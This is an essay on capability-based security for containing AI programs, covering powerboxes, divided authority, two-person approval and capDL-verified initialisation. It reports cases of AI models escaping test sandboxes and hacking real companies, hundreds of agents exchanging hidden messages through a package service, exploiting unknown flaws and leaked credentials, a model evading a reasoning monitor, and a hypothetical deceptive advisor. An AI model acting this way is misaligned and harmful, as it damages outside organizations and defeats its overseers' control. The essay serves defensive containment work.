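Capability designers don't rely on people becoming wiser. They try to make each mistake smaller, and the usual device is the powerbox. NowhereMan (2006), in *The Powerbox*, describes it as the ordinary dialog for opening or saving a file, with a second job. It works like this:

1. A program that holds no capability to any of Cassie's files asks for one.
2. The powerbox, a separate program that she trusts, shows her a list of her files. The first program can neither read this list nor operate it.
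3. Cassie picks a file.
4. The powerbox gives the program a capability to that file and to nothing else.

Cassie would have had to pick a file anyway, so she faces no extra security question. The wiki page *Capability User Interface* gives the general rule for such systems, which is that pointing at a thing also authorizes access to it. According to the reading list *awesome ocap*, Karp, Stiegler and Close followed the rule in SCoopFS, a file-sharing program they described in 2009. Its users never see the encryption or the access checks, because their normal choices about what to share give the software all the information it requires.

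A powerbox removes one of Hardy's conditions, because the user names the target instead of approving one named by the agent, as with a permission prompt. It also removes most of the prompts that wear people out. Anthropic reports that users who reject only 3% of permission prompts reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that people pay more attention when a question is about what they want done. This is weak evidence, since prompts and plans also differ in other ways.

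A persuasive program can give Cassie an excellent reason to pick the wrong file, but each wrong choice gives it only one file. If it asks 1,000 times and she chooses wrongly 1% of the time, it gets about ten files, still far fewer than all of them. The loss can be much larger if a file contains a password, since she has then given away whatever the password opens. It can also be much larger if the program avoids the dialog by asking her to paste in some text or run a command herself. The powerbox doesn't prevent this because it limits only what she grants through it.

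A program whose advice is usually good is a harder case, because it may need no grant at all. Suppose it recommends a supplier, and Cassie signs the contract. She used her own authority, for the purpose for which she has it, and no dialog appeared. Nor is she foolish to trust the program. If each good recommendation gains her G, each bad one costs her L, and one in 1,000 is bad, then always following the advice pays as long as

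999 × G > L

So blind trust is sensible until a decision comes up in which a mistake would lose 999 times the usual gain. A program with a harmful goal could give honest advice until then, and its record up to that point would be genuine.

### Limiting what each person holds

The same designers apply least authority to people. If each employee has only the authority that the job requires, someone who misleads a clerk gains only the clerk's authority. This limit doesn't depend on the clerk's judgement. If the bank's software caps the clerk's payments from an account at $10,000, no requester, however intelligent or eloquent, can get more than that from the account through the clerk alone.

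The word "alone" is the weak point, because a clerk's authority includes whatever colleagues will do when the clerk asks. A clerk who sincerely believes in a request may also argue for it more persuasively than the program did. A finance director who would ignore a message from an AI may well listen to a trusted employee of twenty years.

Dividing authority also achieves less than it seems to. Suppose $1 million is at stake and the program can mislead any given reader with a probability of 10%:

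| Arrangement | Average loss | Chance of losing something | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reader controls $1 million | $100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten readers control $100,000 each, and mistakes are independent | $100,000 | 65% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Ten readers control $100,000 each, and the same message works on all or none | $100,000 | 10% | 10% |
| Ten people control $100,000 each, but only one reads the output | $10,000 | 10% | None, if the reader persuades no colleague |

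Splitting authority over the money among ten readers protects the owner from losing everything, but only if the readers don't all fall for the same message. It doesn't change the average loss. Keeping nine of the ten from reading the output cuts the average loss by nine-tenths, so limiting who reads the output matters more than dividing the authority finely.

When the advice is usually good, this arrangement sacrifices much of its value, because the people with the most authority are often those who could do the most with it. A hospital, for example, would not want to keep an excellent program's diagnoses from the doctors who can treat the patients. The cap holds as long as the owner keeps it in place, but each month of good results makes it look less necessary. If the owner raises it, the bound on what the program can do through people rises too.

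### Requiring two people

*AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that, after the maintainer case, security specialists warned against approval that relies on one person's judgement. The standard alternative is a two-person rule. A capability system can enforce one with a small program that holds the capability for the dangerous action. The program gives each of two people a separate capability to approve, and acts only when both have approved the same request. In the take-grant model, this raises the number of conspirators required by one.

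If a bad request gets past each person with probability m, and their mistakes have a correlation of c, it gets past both with probability

m² + c × m × (1 − m)

For m = 10%, this gives 1% if the mistakes are independent, 5.5% if c is 0.5, and 10% if the two always err together. Two approvers as inattentive as Anthropic's testers (m = 86.4%) would let through about three-quarters of the dangerous commands even if their mistakes were independent. A second approver therefore helps most when the first is already attentive.

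The same experiment gives a clue about correlation, because the testers and the automatic check judged the same commands. The testers caught 13.6% of all the commands, but only 6 of the 116 that the check missed, or 5%. Adding the testers to the check would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The numbers are small, and they compare a person with a program, not two people, but we would expect this pattern if some dangerous commands look harmless to everyone.

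A requester must persuade both approvers unless it can supply one itself. The agent in the maintainer case invented a second reviewer, so a rule that only counted approving accounts could have counted the agent as an approver. Giving the approval capabilities to two known people prevents that, but a capability works for whoever holds it. If one approver lends theirs to the other while on holiday, one person has both votes. An approver might also give theirs to a convincing stranger. In 2002 Yudkowsky suggested games with a committee of gatekeepers and told anyone interested to run them without him. He reports no results, and how much harder a committee is to persuade remains an open question.

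When a program's advice is usually good, its approvers' mistakes become correlated even if the program doesn't try to trick them. Both approvers trust the next request because they have seen the same excellent record, and each may also check less carefully because the other is checking. One remedy is to have the second person work out the answer before reading anything from the program, and to act only if that answer matches the program's recommendation. The program then can't persuade the second person, who has already committed to an answer. This works well for deciding whether an invoice matches an order, but it fails for questions that people can't answer unaided, which are the main reason for wanting advice from a more intelligent program.

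## Authority handed over without anyone intending it

A program has no need to persuade anyone if it already holds the authority it wants. A confinement theorem limits a program to what it can reach from the capabilities it starts with, and the theorem is equally true if someone included one of them by mistake. Suppose an operator means to give program p the set of capabilities I, but p actually starts with the set A. The theorem guarantees that

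changes(p) ⊆ reach(A)

whereas the operator is relying on

changes(p) ⊆ reach(I)

The operator has unknowingly handed over any authority that is in reach(A) but not in reach(I). The kernel proofs assume that the system starts with the intended capabilities, so whoever sets up the system has to prevent this gap. In 2026 it emerged that models from four AI companies had got into other organizations' computers during tests, mostly through gaps of this kind.

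### An internet connection that nobody knew was open

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during tests of the models' hacking skills. Each test asked the model to find a piece of secret text on another machine in a made-up setting. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that ran the test environment, had left the connection open without either company knowing. Claude could therefore reach the internet without breaking through any boundary.

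Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which this had led to a break-in. In four of them, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the last, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first two organizations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

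Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, but after closer study it concluded that the models had played down strong evidence to the contrary, and that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It still thinks that none of this would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended.

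Irregular had tested other companies' models too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta and OpenAI also reached the internet and compromised outside organizations. Meta confirmed that its evaluator had misconfigured the test, according to EDRM's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* (2026).

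Gemini got into three companies' systems in May, and the case became public in September. Moon (2026), in *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, attributes it to the same kind of mistake. Google says the model stopped each time once it identified the company as real. Qazinform's *Google says Gemini breached 3 companies during security test* adds that Google saw no need for public disclosure because the model's own safety mechanisms had stopped it. But the model stopped only after it had got in, so those mechanisms limited the damage but did not make up for the missing boundary.

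Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the tester's account. Its engineers had invented a company name for a scenario and checked that no real company used it, but they missed a little-known website with a matching address. The instructions gave the target's name and its address inside the test network. In a handful of runs, models targeted the real website instead. Irregular says such incidents occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

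That rarity helps explain why nobody noticed. If 1 run in 10,000 goes wrong, a rehearsal of 1,000 runs has about a 90% chance (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of showing no problem. Watching what programs do is a slower way to find out what they can do than testing their access directly. One attempt to connect to an outside address from the test machine would have revealed the open connection at once.

### A service that could reach further than its users

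OpenAI's agents got out by a more complicated route in July. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes tests in which each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. The agents needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use an internal service that fetched packages from outside. Many of the containers shared one credential for this service.

In the terms of the object-capability model, the arrangement looked like this:

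agent 1 → package service → internet

agent 2 → package service

An arrangement-only bound would have included the internet and the other agents from the start. OpenAI was relying on a behavioural bound, which assumed that the service would supply only packages.

The separation between agents failed first. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organization METR, found that agents could leave messages for each other using only the rights they needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way. The designers of the package service had not set out to keep its users apart.

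The route to the internet took more skill. OpenAI reports that two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second then tried to connect to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. It remained confined until it exploited the package service, a deputy that those controls allowed to connect.

Once outside, agents found login credentials that users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, had left exposed on the public internet. They used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach its production servers and four private code repositories. METR counted about 700 agents that took part. The agents also used the computers of a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Modal's technology chief, whom Willison quotes, said that the customer had let anyone on the internet run code on them, and that Modal's own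 isolation had held.

OpenAI had received warnings. Agents had used the service to reach the internet in May. In late June an alert led staff to the message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential from new containers and closed the flaws it knew about. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and within about a day agents had reached the internet through the service again.

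The table separates the ways in which these programs got their authority.

| Case | State of the boundary | Source of the extra authority | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Irregular's tests | Missing | An internet connection left open | In how many of the 141,006 runs the connection was really open |
| Meta's and OpenAI's models in Irregular's tests | Missing | The same kind of mistake | Most details of what the models did |
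| Gemini in Irregular's tests | Missing | The same kind of mistake | Whether Gemini found or guessed some of the logins |
| OpenAI's agents exchanging messages | Missing | A package service that did not separate its users | How much the agents communicated by other routes |
| OpenAI's agents reaching the internet | Broken at the sandbox, then crossed through a service | The package service's own access to the internet | How much of the activity the investigators' data missed |
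| Hugging Face | Broken, with the help of exposed credentials | Users' logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems | What the agents were mainly after |
| Modal's customer | Missing | A service open to anyone | Why the customer left it open |

Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reports that Gemini found some of its logins in public, while Qazinform reports that it guessed them from public information. Irregular traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic describes three different ones, and neither account explains the difference.

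OpenAI and METR also disagree about why the agents acted as they did. OpenAI says they were looking for the solutions to their tasks, whereas METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, each extremely long. They left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, and did not check the claims in OpenAI's report.

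### Whether a duller program would have done the same

Modest ability was enough where the boundary was missing. Anthropic says that Claude used basic techniques and found no complex flaws. Irregular says that the mistaken target was easy for most frontier models to break into, so the incident reveals little about any particular model. A much weaker program might still have given up, because the runs in Anthropic's four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. But the authority was available to any program that tried to use it, and an ordinary criminal could have used it too.

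Ability mattered more at OpenAI. Agents could leave messages using a right they all had, but getting from the package service to the internet required previously unknown flaws that a less capable program would probably not have found. The number of agents and their persistence also mattered. METR concludes that the agents together reached some milestones that none could have reached alone. OpenAI found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to join the message board. Agents with an impossible task and plenty of time explored everything they could reach. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had not been solved by any model, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

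More capable models were not always more likely to misuse unintended access. When Anthropic rebuilt part of the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Training can evidently change how often a program uses excess authority. A 30% rate is still far too high for an operator who has left a connection open, and Anthropic is cautious about applying the simulation's results to the real world.

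Monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run do seem likely to become less effective as models improve. Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind, which look for sabotage or recklessness. They caught the other incidents but missed the one with Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block an action during a run, caught the behaviour reliably. A closed connection would have required no judgement about the model's reasoning.

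### Checking what a program will hold before it runs

An operator can compare A with I only if both are written down. seL4's developers created a language for this purpose, called capDL, short for capability distribution language. A capDL description lists every kernel object in a system and every capability that each component will hold, along with the rights it carries. The check then goes as follows:

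1. The designers write the description, or generate it from a higher-level plan of the components and their connections.
2. Before anything runs, they test the description against their policy. For example, they can search for any chain of capabilities that leads from the untrusted component to the network card.
3. When the machine starts, the kernel gives the remaining authority to one program, the initialiser. It creates the listed objects and hands out the listed capabilities.
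4. The untrusted component starts only after that, with what the description gives it.

The third step could undo the others if the initialiser made a mistake. In *Formally Verified System Initialisation* (2013), Boyton, Andronick and colleagues therefore wrote a formal model of the initialiser and proved, with a computer checking the steps, that it produces the described state. In outline, for a description D and the state s that the initialiser leaves behind:

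wellformed(D) ⟹ s matches D

They connected this proof to the existing proof of the kernel. The result covers a model of the initialiser, so the program that implements the model could still contain a mistake. But it replaces the assumption that the system starts with the intended capabilities with two smaller assumptions: that the implementation follows the model, and that D is what the designers wanted.

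If somebody had described Irregular's test this way, the search in step 2 would have found any capability the agent's machine held to a network card with a live connection, regardless of the prompt. In OpenAI's arrangement, it would have found the chain from the agent through the package service to the internet. The designers would then have had to remove a link or justify trusting the service with every request an agent could send. The search doesn't require anyone to predict what the agent will do, so its result holds for an agent of any intelligence.

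The check can't show whether the designers' intentions are right. If they believe the agent should have the network card, the initialiser will provide it. The check also covers only what the description includes, and a list of kernel objects on one machine doesn't show what a remote computer will do at the agent's request.

### Why ordinary permissions are harder to check

An ordinary cloud system has no single list of what an agent can reach. That information is split among the network rules, the settings of each service, and the accounts and tokens that the services accept, and different people maintain these records. OpenAI's rules also varied with the workload, because some tasks needed packages or web pages and others needed neither.

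The records also keep changing. OpenAI warns that gaps can come from several seemingly unrelated changes made over days or weeks. A change to one service can look harmless to the person making it but complete a chain that someone else's change began. A test that nobody edits can also go wrong if somebody registers a website under the name of its fictional company, so Irregular now wants to recheck names continuously.

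Some of the authority isn't in the operator's records. OpenAI had no list of the Hugging Face credentials that other people had exposed, and could not have revoked them all itself. Because a login works for anyone who knows it, an internet connection gives the program access to everything that strangers have failed to protect. The operator cannot write down reach(A) for such a connection, and the safest assumption is that it is very large.

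Account systems may also let a program change permissions, including its own. The operator then faces Harrison and colleagues' question of where a right might end up, and has to choose rules simple enough that the answer can be computed.

OpenAI's remedy is to have its own models regularly attack its environments to check whether the important limits still hold. This suits a system that changes every day, and it can catch mistakes that a written description leaves out. But it has the same weakness as searching for bugs with the best current model, because a more capable attacker may find what that model missed.

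### What tighter limits cost

The simplest way to avoid handing over too much authority is to hand over almost none, as in Lampson's total isolation. But Irregular argues that realistic tests of hacking sometimes need controlled internet access, since real attackers use the internet. OpenAI gave its agents a package service because programmers install packages. In both cases the access had a sensible purpose, and the trouble came from access beyond what that purpose required.

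After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from its research containers. Under its new rules, high-risk workloads may have no "direct or transitive" access to the internet, and those that need web pages may get them only from a service that supplies stored pages. This is close to Lampson's transitivity rule. But an agent that needs a page or package nobody has stored must wait for a person to add it, or fail.

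Agents that work for customers need more authority. An agent that books a trip has to read a calendar, search for flights, pay and receive the confirmation. Its owner could give it a capability to spend up to $800 with one airline this week, instead of her card number. But then the agent can't switch to the train if the airline cancels, and she has to write a new grant for the next trip. Giving it her card number avoids both problems, so the larger grant is more convenient.

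Grants also accumulate, because people notice a missing permission when it stops the work, but an unnecessary one causes no trouble until something misuses it. If an agent receives λ new grants a week and keeps each for T weeks, it will eventually hold about λT grants. At three new grants a week, it holds three if each lasts a week and 156 if each lasts a year.

Two permissions that are fairly safe separately can be dangerous together. Permission to read private email is fairly safe in an agent that can't send anything, and so is permission to post on a public website in an agent that knows no secrets. An agent with both permissions can publish the email. The number of pairs also grows faster than the number of permissions. Three permissions make 3 pairs, but 156 make 12,090 (156 × 155 / 2). Nobody is likely to review that many by hand, and reviewing each new permission by itself would miss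 the dangerous combinations.

Operators can look for excess access by comparing what an agent holds with what it uses. The gap was wide in the Irregular cases, where the tasks were not supposed to need the connection at all. Anthropic found break-ins in only 6 of 141,006 runs, about 0.004%, though that figure leaves out harmless uses of the connection.

Withdrawing every right an agent hasn't used for three months would remove many of these leftover rights. It would also remove the right to file a tax return, which the agent needs once a year, and would keep any excessive right the agent uses every day. A log records what the agent did with its access, so someone who understands the task still has to decide which rights the agent needed.
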